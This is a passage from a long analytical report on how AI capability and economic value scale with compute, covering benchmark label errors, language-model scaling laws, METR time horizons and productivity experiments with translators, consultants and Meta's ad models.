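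However, the remaining error is much lower than it looks. EVA-02, the best of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, gets 8.7% wrong on the original labels. It gets 3.1% wrong on pictures with a single labeled object whose original label was confirmed, which make up 57% of the test. Those pictures are probably easier than the rest, so 3.1% understates the model's overall error, but it is below the target that Thompson and colleagues estimated would cost $100 billion to reach.

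The CoNLL test had the same problem. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) corrected 7% of the dataset's labels, including 9.4% of those in the part used for testing. They found that 47% of the mistakes a leading model appeared to make on the old labels were correct answers. On the corrected labels, the best models scored 97.1%, an error of 2.9%. The record error on the old labels in 2022 was 5.4%, and on the revision's curve, reducing that to 2.9% takes about 10 billion times the compute. Most of that gap came from the labels, which were corrected mostly by two people reading newspaper sentences.

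### The scale and the edge of the test

Because error rates can't go below zero, anyone who values compute by mistakes avoided will find diminishing returns, whatever the technology. The same results can also be measured by the number of pictures between mistakes, which has no upper limit. A model with 11.5% error makes a mistake about once every 9 pictures, and one with 5% error makes one every 20. This measure is better for a job with many steps in a row, for the reasons in the previous section, but counting mistakes avoided is better for a job where each mistake costs a fixed sum to correct. The fit doesn't show which kind of job customers have.

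For two of the five tests, "error" is also a loose term. Thompson and colleagues calculated it as 100 minus the score. The WMT score measures how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation, so a correct sentence in different words loses marks, and one professional translator would score far below 100 against another. The MS COCO score depends partly on how tightly the model draws its boxes around objects, so an error of 46.7% doesn't mean that the model missed half the objects. The most ambitious target in the 2020 paper is 10% error, which no customer would recognize as a level of quality on either test.

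The largest omission from this measure is everything the benchmarks don't test. For the revision, Thompson and colleagues used only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, so they excluded generative models of language and audio. Their magazine article cites GPT-3 as an example of high costs, but their measure of output doesn't include the work the model could do.

Results from 2026 show how much this measure can miss. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, on ImageNet. It got 27.5% wrong on the original labels, while ResNet-50, designed in 2015, gets 23.9% wrong according to Beyer and colleagues. (Volkov and colleagues left out pictures with no valid category, which slightly favors GPT-5.4 in this comparison.) Correcting the labels lowers GPT-5.4's error to 22.4%, still far higher than that of specialized vision models.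 Measured by error on the original labels, GPT-5.4 is worse than a model designed about a decade earlier, despite the rise in spending since then. But GPT-5.4 can also write software and answer questions about a contract, while ResNet-50 can only sort pictures into 1,000 categories.

### Cost limit or loss of interest

On the original labels, the forecast that researchers would miss the targets has held up so far. By 2022 none of the five tests had reached its first target. The best MS COCO system in the revision's survey still had 36.7% error, against a target of 30%. On ImageNet, the recent trend cited in the magazine article pointed to 5% error by 2025. *OmniVec* (2023) reported 7.6%, and *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2025) reported 6.4%. *OmniVec2* also gives 10.7% in another comparison, so 6.4% is an unreliable record, and the 8.7% for EVA-02 is the safer figure.

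It is less clear that cost was the reason. If the 6.4% figure is right, the 2020 curve implies a cost of about $3.7 billion. *OmniVec2* comes from two researchers at Typeface, a software company that is unlikely to have paid for a training run of that size. Even after allowing for five years of better methods, at the rate Thompson and colleagues estimated, the cost would be around $80 million. As on MS COCO, the record seems to have improved at a much lower cost than the curve implied.

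The record alone can't show whether a team gave up on a test because the next point cost too much or because it was worth nothing. Frontier companies' other spending helps to separate the two explanations. They were increasing their compute investment about threefold a year over much of this period, so they had the money for more expensive runs, but they spent it on general models that do poorly on ImageNet.

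Researchers haven't abandoned ImageNet, either. Volkov and colleagues write that ImageNet accuracy is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition and appears in almost every paper on a new vision design. Researchers can use it to compare two designs without paying to train a record-setting model. The most likely explanation is that the last few points were no longer worth the expense, partly because so many of them depended on wrong labels. The evidence for this is strongest for ImageNet and CoNLL, where later studies checked the labels, and thin for the other three tests.

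### Where error is the right measure

Benchmark error works well when the task is fixed, the test resembles the job, and someone knows what a mistake costs or how many are acceptable. Suppose a delivery company uses a model to read the labels on 100 million parcels a year, and each misread label costs 50 cents to fix. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% would cut the annual cost of mistakes from $5 million to $2.5 million.

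If the 10% model cost $10,000 to train and the ninth power holds, the 5% model costs about $5 million and pays for itself in two years. With the revision's exponent of 12.5, it costs $58 million and takes 23 years to pay for itself. In that case the company should stop at 10%. It can decide this without a theory of what AI is worth to the economy, but it needs a good estimate of the exponent for its own task. It could get one by training a few models of different sizes, keeping in mind the warning that some designs look good only because their small versions are bad.

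The company also has to measure error on its own parcels. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on new pictures collected to closely imitate ImageNet. It fell by about 45% on pictures of objects at unusual angles or in unusual settings. The company should also check its test labels before paying for a bigger model, because a badly labeled test could lead it to pay more for a model that makes more mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that ResNet-18, a small network, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of mislabeled pictures were 6% higher.

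## Prediction loss and the range of tasks a model can do

The parcel company can rely on an error rate because its model has one job. Developers of general-purpose language models, which do many tasks, track training by the prediction loss, which falls very slowly as compute grows. As compute has grown, these models have also gone from writing a passable paragraph to finishing programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. A forecaster has to decide which of these two trends to plot against cost.

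### What the loss counts

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text kept out of training. A model that splits its probability evenly among 403 candidates, one of them right, has a loss of 6. If it splits its probability evenly among only 20, its loss is 3.

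Predicting text takes a wide range of skills, because people can put almost any problem into words. To predict the next line of a program or a proof well, a model needs some of the skill that went into writing it. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay on the scaling paradox, gives this as a main reason why scaling worked. A single number, the prediction loss, could track a model's competence across a huge range of subjects.

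### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes on web text at OpenAI. The loss fell as a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. They advised developers with more compute to use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for more text.

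Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 400 models trained at DeepMind and recommended instead that parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took about as much compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. A scaling law therefore describes the returns to compute for one training recipe, and a better recipe can lower the whole loss curve.

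Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text. Some of what people write, such as the surname of a stranger in a news story, is unpredictable however much compute is used.

### Ord's paradox

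Ord starts from the 2020 exponent. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, compute has to grow with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The charts in the 2020 paper show this, with the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. By the same reasoning, text has to grow with the 11th power of accuracy and parameters with the 13th. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the loss again would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that at the halving after that "probably it's game over".

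Ord sees the same pattern in benchmark scores. In 2024 OpenAI published a chart for o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers. Scores on a hard mathematics contest rose in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually regard such exponential growth in resources as the mark of a brute-force method. Ord thinks better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they cut the compute needed by a constant factor, about threefold a year, without changing the exponent.

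Improvement by a constant factor every year matters a great deal for a budget, though. Ord uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate developers cover a factor of a million in about 5.6 years, while the compute they actually run rises about 2,300-fold. If a dollar also buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, the rate Hao and Merrill used, spending rises about 400-fold, and a $10 million training run becomes a $4 billion one. That is a lot to spend to halve prediction loss, but it is far below the $10 trillion that a millionfold increase in spending would imply.

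### What the same curve looks like in other units

A millionfold increase in compute halves the loss from 6 to 3, and it cuts the number of tokens the model is choosing among twentyfold, from 403 to 20. Either measure of the gain is legitimate, but neither is based on what customers do.

The floor of 1.69 changes the numbers even more. Only the part of the loss above the floor can shrink. If a developer divides compute between parameters and text in the way that minimizes Hoffmann's formula, each tenfold increase removes about 30% of that part, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million. Ord counts the 2022 results as worse news than the 2020 ones, because the loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts. A floor produces exactly that bend, since the total can hardly move once most of what remains is unpredictable. (The floor is an extrapolation from the fit.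 If the true one is lower, halving the distance to it takes more than 90 times the compute.)

The table applies the formula to Ord's figures for the compute that went into three OpenAI models. OpenAI didn't divide its compute according to the formula, so the real losses were different. The last row gives each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, as estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

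| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 4 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Loss, by formula | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Loss above the floor | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Time horizon | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 4 to 5 minutes |

Each step took about 70 times the compute. Total loss fell by 11% and then by 6%, so returns seem to be diminishing. The part of the loss above the floor fell by almost half both times, so returns seem steady. The time horizon grew about fourfold and then about thirtyfold, so returns seem to be increasing. Some of GPT-4's gain came from better data and extra training for following instructions, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

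### New abilities from small changes in loss

The other reply to Ord is that people want a low loss only for the abilities that come with it. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can get much better at programming while hardly improving on the average web page. Developers encourage this by training on more code and mathematics, so ability can rise faster than the loss on web text falls. Ability can also rise more slowly than the loss falls. Ord told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4.5 had ten times the compute of GPT-4, that the improvement was hard to see, and that it was worse at quite a few things. Under the 2020 exponent, ten times the compute should cut the loss by at most 11%.

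GPT-3 is the strongest example for the optimists. GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing fairly convincingly. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do arithmetic after seeing a few examples in the prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. To measure the effect of size, OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition right about half the time and three-digit addition less than 10% of the time. The full 175-billion-parameter model got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Training the full model took about 13 times as much compute, an increase that lowers the loss by only 12% under the 2020 exponent.

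Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like this one in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rose steeply. If abilities arrive this way, a forecaster can't tell from past scores whether the next tenfold increase will produce a valuable skill or little improvement.

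Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates the jumps. An exact-match test counts a sum as right only if every digit is right. If accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of five-digit answers that are completely right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When they rescored models' arithmetic with a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, they also found that small models scored slightly above chance. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

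Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that the loss on a task often improves while accuracy is still flat. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice tasks, and partial credit for long answers can't explain those.

Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on prediction, because a smooth measure lets a forecaster fit a curve to small models and extend it to larger ones. The jumps in whole-answer accuracy still matter. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so for that work the model does go from useless to useful over a short range of compute. A forecaster should extrapolate the smooth measure first, then use the result to estimate how often whole answers will be correct.

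### An index built from many benchmarks

Arithmetic is one task, and a cost-limit forecast for general models needs a measure of many. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines around 50 benchmarks and 200 models into one number per model. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a plain average would depend on which ones a developer happened to run. The index instead uses item-response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to compare students who sat different papers:

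score = σ(a·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. A rise from 88% to 95% therefore counts as much on the index as a rise from 50% to 73%, which corrects for the way plain scores flatten as they approach 100%. When models score close to 100% on a benchmark, a harder one can extend the scale.

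The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale, and a model that scores 300 wouldn't be twice as capable as GPT-5 in any useful sense. The index has risen in a roughly straight line over stretches of several years while compute multiplied every year, so each tenfold increase in compute came with roughly the same gain in points.

Epoch AI found that the index and several other measures began to climb faster around 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. It cautioned that the speedup may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Benchmarks released since then have concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that reasoning models are trained on. If the newer tests separate such models more sharply than the old ones, and the formula doesn't fully correct for this, the index will climb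 faster even if general ability doesn't.

The latest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses internal data from Anthropic and estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interval around that estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI doing some of the research, so a forecaster who credits all of it to compute will overstate the returns to compute. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

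Equal steps on the index needn't be equally useful either. Davidson (2026) concluded from the same assessment, in *Updates from METR report*, that a moderate rise in the index had come with a large rise in the amount of useful research work AI does.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a unit that everyone understands, the hours a skilled person needs for a job. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built the version that ran until May 2026:

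1. METR designed 228 software tasks, each with a program that checks the answer.
2. Software engineers tried each task, usually about four times in all, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid results and used an expert's value.
3. Each AI model attempted the tasks, repeatedly.
4. For each model, METR fitted a curve to its chance of success p on tasks that take people a time t: log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t).
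5. The time horizon is the t at which p is one half, which works out to 2^(α/β).

If β is 0.5 and the horizon is two hours, the model will complete about 62% of one-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. It will complete 80% of tasks that take about 18 minutes, so a customer who needs that level of reliability can only use it for tasks much shorter than two hours.

A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks, but it mostly succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of the pairs of model and task, every run had the same result, where independent chances would have given about 60%. This is better for customers than a 50% chance on every task, because they can learn which jobs to give the model.

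In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, based on METR's tests of public models, capabilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### How the tasks distort the horizon

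By early 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite could barely distinguish between strong models any more. METR's November update added longer tasks for this reason. Saturation mostly makes time horizon estimates noisy, whereas on a plain benchmark score it would have looked like a slowdown in progress.

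Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the level of METR's time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled engineers, the doubling time could be wrong as well, but this remains untested.

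Equal multiples on METR's chart also don't represent equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The choice of tasks causes the largest distortion. All 228 are software tasks that a program can grade, so a long time horizon on them is direct evidence of ability in software but only indirect evidence of ability in other fields. When METR applied the method to questions about videos, the time people needed was a poor predictor of which questions AI answered correctly, and other researchers have found the same for a wide range of office work. The November update included more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom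 America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google released on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Because the gap is growing rather than staying a constant factor, the trend on real work is slower and not just delayed, though five months at one company is a short record.

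### Time horizon against compute

Researchers have fitted a curve relating loss to compute, but for years they plotted the time horizon only against calendar date. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to relate the horizon to compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They estimated how much compute OpenAI used for research and training each year from 2018 to 2025. On a logarithmic chart, this compute and the time horizons of OpenAI's models both rose in nearly straight lines with almost the same slope, so the horizon grew roughly in proportion to compute over those years, with no sign of diminishing returns.

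The argument for a causal link is that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because it requires experiments. If compute and the horizon have both grown at constant rates, the argument implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

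As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly. After allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation over a ten-thousandfold range of compute. The gains leveled off somewhat at the top of that range. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, and correcting for that raised the figure to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive because it rests on two families.

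Their result gives a rough idea of how much a single larger training run lengthens the horizon. Horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, and compute grew at about the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as a further 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. These figures imply that ten times the compute, with the algorithms unchanged, makes the horizon about three times as long. The rest of the growth came from better algorithms, which also took compute to develop.

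They then used OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those plans, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts. This is a cost-limit forecast in the sense used here, except that it uses task length instead of benchmark error. It predicts that progress will be delayed but will not end.

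The weak point is the assumption that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out AI speeding up its own development without more compute. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI's own work already accounts for much of the recent speedup. Horizons have also grown faster than computing capacity. METR's January estimate is that horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, while Amodei puts the growth of the industry's computing capacity at about threefold a year. More efficient chips make up only part of the difference.

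### The kind of compute

"Ten times the compute" can also refer to different uses of compute. A developer can use it for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, or for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The developer can also use it for inference, letting the finished model work longer on each question.

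Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns to inference compute and reinforcement-learning compute. Scores on the contest mathematics test typically rose from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute. The same rise took about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Ord estimated that it takes about 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the reinforcement-learning compute to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pre-training compute.

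Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first, because developers had spent so little on it. Going from o1 to o3 multiplied spending on reinforcement learning by ten, but by Ord's illustrative figures it raised the total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that developers had almost used up the cheap gains and might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Time horizons have kept rising since then. Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Ord's estimates of the returns to reinforcement learning may still be right, since better algorithms and AI's help with research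 can raise the horizon too.

### Straight lines, exponentials and what to report

The same data can show steady or exponential progress in AI, depending on the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, similar to Epoch's index, that isn't converted into human hours. After rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched the logarithm of METR's horizons. The scores rise in nearly a straight line, while the horizons grow exponentially, because people need many times longer for tasks that are only a few steps harder.

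The table puts the estimates in this section side by side.

| Input multiplied by ten | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations, 2020 recipe | Loss | 11% less |
| Training operations, 2022 recipe | Loss above the floor | 30% less |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | Score on contest mathematics | about 15 points more |
| Inference compute | Score on contest mathematics | about 30 points more |
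| Training operations, same algorithms | Time horizon | about 3 times as long |
| All research and training operations, 2018–2025 | Time horizon | about 10 times as long |

A reader could use the first row to argue that scaling is failing, or the last row to argue that it is thriving. A usable claim about returns therefore has to state which kind of compute it counts, whether in operations or dollars, whether the algorithms stayed the same, and which measure and tasks define the output. It also has to state whether each quantity goes up by equal amounts or equal multiples, since a straight line on a logarithmic axis can represent either very poor returns or very good ones.

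Ord's claim is correct if it means that, with the 2020 training recipe, halving the total loss on web text takes about a million times as many training operations. This wording makes clear that the training method is fixed and that the unpredictable part of the text counts as error.

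## Turning capability into the value of work

Prediction loss and time horizon don't measure economic value. To estimate the value of a better model, a forecaster needs cases where a model improved and someone recorded what happened to sales, pay or working time. The most direct evidence comes from companies that replaced the model inside a product they were already selling. Randomised experiments on workers are less direct. Tests that compare a model's work with a professional's are the least direct of the three, but they cover many more kinds of job.

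### Better translation on eBay

In 2014 the online marketplace eBay began replacing Bing Translator with its own translation system. When a shopper in Latin America typed a search in Spanish, the new system translated it into English, found matching listings and showed their titles in Spanish. Buyers and sellers didn't have to do anything differently. eBay had three linguists judge both systems' translations of its 500 most common searches. At least two of them accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations and 84.4% of Bing's.

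Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, treated the switch as a natural experiment. They took the change in US exports on eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America and subtracted the change in exports on eBay to countries that didn't get the new system. This removes anything that affects all countries at once, such as holiday shopping. In the year before the switch, exports to the two groups had moved together. American sellers might have sold more to Mexico by selling less to China, which would exaggerate the effect, so they repeated the analysis with offline US exports to the same Latin American countries as the comparison group, and the results were similar.

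Exports rose by between 17.5% and 20.9%, depending on the number of months counted. The estimate in the published version of the study is lower, at 10.9%. The gain was larger for items with long titles, cheap items and inexperienced buyers, as one would expect if the translation caused it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of γ, the exponent that links value to error in the profit calculation. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, the share of item titles with an acceptable translation rose from 82% to 90%, so the error rate fell from 18% to 10%. If that raised sales by 10.9%, γ is about 0.18. The 2018 estimate and the search figures give about 0.27. Halving translation errors would then raise sales by 13% to 21%, whereas a γ of 4.5 implies a 23-fold rise in value.

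The eBay case gives no estimate of the returns to compute. The system matched phrases statistically and learned partly from eBay's own data, so the improvement didn't come from a bigger training run. Brynjolfsson also warned against generalising from it. eBay could swap one translation system for another and change nothing else, while most companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit from AI.

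### Advertising models and Meta's chips

Meta has reported gains in advertising alongside increases in compute. Its systems predict which ad a person is likely to click on or buy from. In 2025 it introduced GEM, a large model that passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that choose the ads. Meta (2025) wrote that its new training software used 16 times as many GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) and used each one 1.43 times as efficiently, for 23 times the effective compute. In the second quarter of 2025, GEM raised conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed.

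If the extra compute caused the whole gain and Meta's revenue rises in step with conversions, then β, the exponent that links value to compute spending, is between 0.009 and 0.016. Meta's advertising revenue was $58.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $232 billion a year. Under the rule C = βV, Meta should spend $2.2 billion to $3.6 billion a year on training such a model. Both assumptions are generous, since GEM also had a new design, and V should exclude the cost of running the ad system. Even so, Meta is in a similar position to the $200 billion company in the earlier example.

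In the last quarter of 2025, Meta doubled the number of GPUs that train GEM. Finance chief Susan Li told investors on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the extra GPUs and a new model architecture together brought 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1% more conversions on Instagram. Because Meta made both changes at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the GPUs contributed.

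The revenue gain needed to cover the cost of the chips is easier to work out. One percent of Meta's advertising revenue is about $2.3 billion a year. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, a GPU running all year costs about $26,000, so a 1% gain in revenue would pay for roughly 88,000 GPUs, and a 0.1% gain would pay for nearly 9,000. Meta had said in November that it trained GEM on "thousands" of GPUs.

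Architecture mattered at least as much. Meta said that a redesign in the third quarter of 2025 had doubled the gain it got from adding a given amount of data and compute. In the same quarter it also increased its use of inference compute by testing a model that uses more compute and data each time it ranks ads. According to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, the model raised Instagram conversions by over 2%.

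All these figures come from the company, which has no reason to publicise the bigger models that didn't help. Conversions aren't revenue, but Li reported that the average price of an ad had risen 6% in a year, largely because ads worked better, so some of the gain became revenue. Part of that revenue may be money advertisers would otherwise have spent elsewhere, which counts as a return for Meta's shareholders but not for the economy.

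### Translators with larger and smaller models

Isolating the effect of compute on ordinary work requires assigning models of different sizes at random. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, did this with 300 professional translators. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, taking about ten minutes on each. Each translator did one text alone, as a measure of skill, then five more with one of 13 language models or with no AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of 7. Everyone received $10 for finishing, plus a $2 bonus for a grade of 6 or more.

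Access to a model cut the average time per text from 601 seconds to 414. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute was associated with 12.3% less time per text, grades a quarter of a point higher, and a 16.1% rise in earnings per minute, which combine speed and quality. Translators who had been slow on the first text saved much more time than fast ones, at 21.1% for each tenfold increase in compute compared with 4.9%.

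A 16.1% rise for ten times the compute is equivalent to a β of about 0.065. The earlier calculation, in which a dollar buys 4.1 times as much useful calculation each year as the year before, would then justify raising training budgets by only about 10% a year. But the experiment fixed both the job and the number of jobs, so it measured only how much faster a translator gets through a text that even a small model can help with. It left out the value of work that becomes possible only with a larger model, and of translations that nobody would have paid for at the old price. So 0.065 is probably too low for forecasting total spending.

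### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried the same design on more varied work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as evaluating contracts, analysing a product test, or correcting a junior colleague's report on investing in Greece. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants received one of 13 models or none. Acceptable work earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more out of 7 earned another $15.

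| Ten times the training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | about 6% less, not statistically significant |
| Grade of the worker's output, out of 7 | 0.25 higher | no change |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | $0.19 more | $0.22 more, not statistically significant |

Merali reports the 6% as 6.3%. The underlying regression estimates 5.9% less time, which is equivalent to 6.3% more work per hour. The standard error implies a wide 95% interval, from about 16% less time to 6% more time, so the data are compatible with compute making no difference.

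The yearly trend is firmer. Participants took about 8% less time for each year newer their model was. To divide this between compute and better algorithms, Merali multiplied the compute estimate by the growth of training compute, about sixfold a year. Compute accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 points, and Merali assigned the remaining 3.5 to algorithms. The abstract gives the split as 56% to 44%, but the discussion gives 58% to 42%, which matches these figures.

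This split is too uncertain to use in a forecast. The compute estimate is so imprecise that compute's share could be anything from none of the yearly gain to all of it. The two estimates also cover different participants. The yearly trend includes those without AI, whom Merali dated to November 2022, but the compute estimate includes only those who had a model. So part of what Merali credits to better algorithms may be the benefit of having any model at all.

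### What the average hides

The largest figure Merali reports in the second experiment is an 81% gain in base earnings per minute from AI. That gain is relative to $0.69 a minute, the regression's baseline for one particular profession and task. Relative to the whole control group's average of $0.98, the gain is 50%.

Average time fell far less, by only 6%, or 9% after adjusting for profession and task, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap is probably there because some participants finished very quickly with AI. For example, two people who each need 25 minutes for a $15 task earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes with AI and the other takes 45, their average time is still 25 minutes, so an employer who needs both tasks done saves nothing. But their average earnings per minute nearly triple, to $1.67.

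Merali's estimate of how much AI will raise US productivity depends on which of these measures is used. The estimate multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%), labor's share of their cost (57%) and the average gain on those tasks over the next decade. For the gain, Merali started from 81% and assumed that task times would fall 8% a year for five years, to the midpoint of the decade, which raised it to 175%. The product is a 20% rise in productivity. Starting from a 50% gain gives about 14%, and starting from the 6% fall in average time gives about 7%.

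All three versions assume that models keep improving at the same pace. If that requires compute to grow sixfold each year, models at the midpoint will have used more than 8,000 times as much compute as today's. Forecasters can't use a productivity figure that assumes this growth to judge whether anyone can afford it.

### When people hold the model back

For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also graded the unaided work of 11 of the models. A tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by about half a point, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People working without AI averaged 3.5, and people working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used. They improved on the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but made the strongest models' work worse.

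Merali's explanation is that people can improve only work close to their own standard, and pull better work back toward that standard. The pay may have contributed, because any grade from 2 to 4 earned the same $15, so a participant who didn't expect to reach a 5 did best by finishing quickly. But someone with one of the strongest models could often have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged, so many participants evidently couldn't tell how good that answer was.

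The returns to compute therefore depend on how a company uses the model. A consultancy whose staff rewrite every report won't get better reports from a model with ten times the compute, though it may get them slightly faster. If it sends out the model's reports unedited, it gets the half-point improvement but is also responsible for the model's mistakes. The translators produced better work with larger models, so the ceiling isn't universal.

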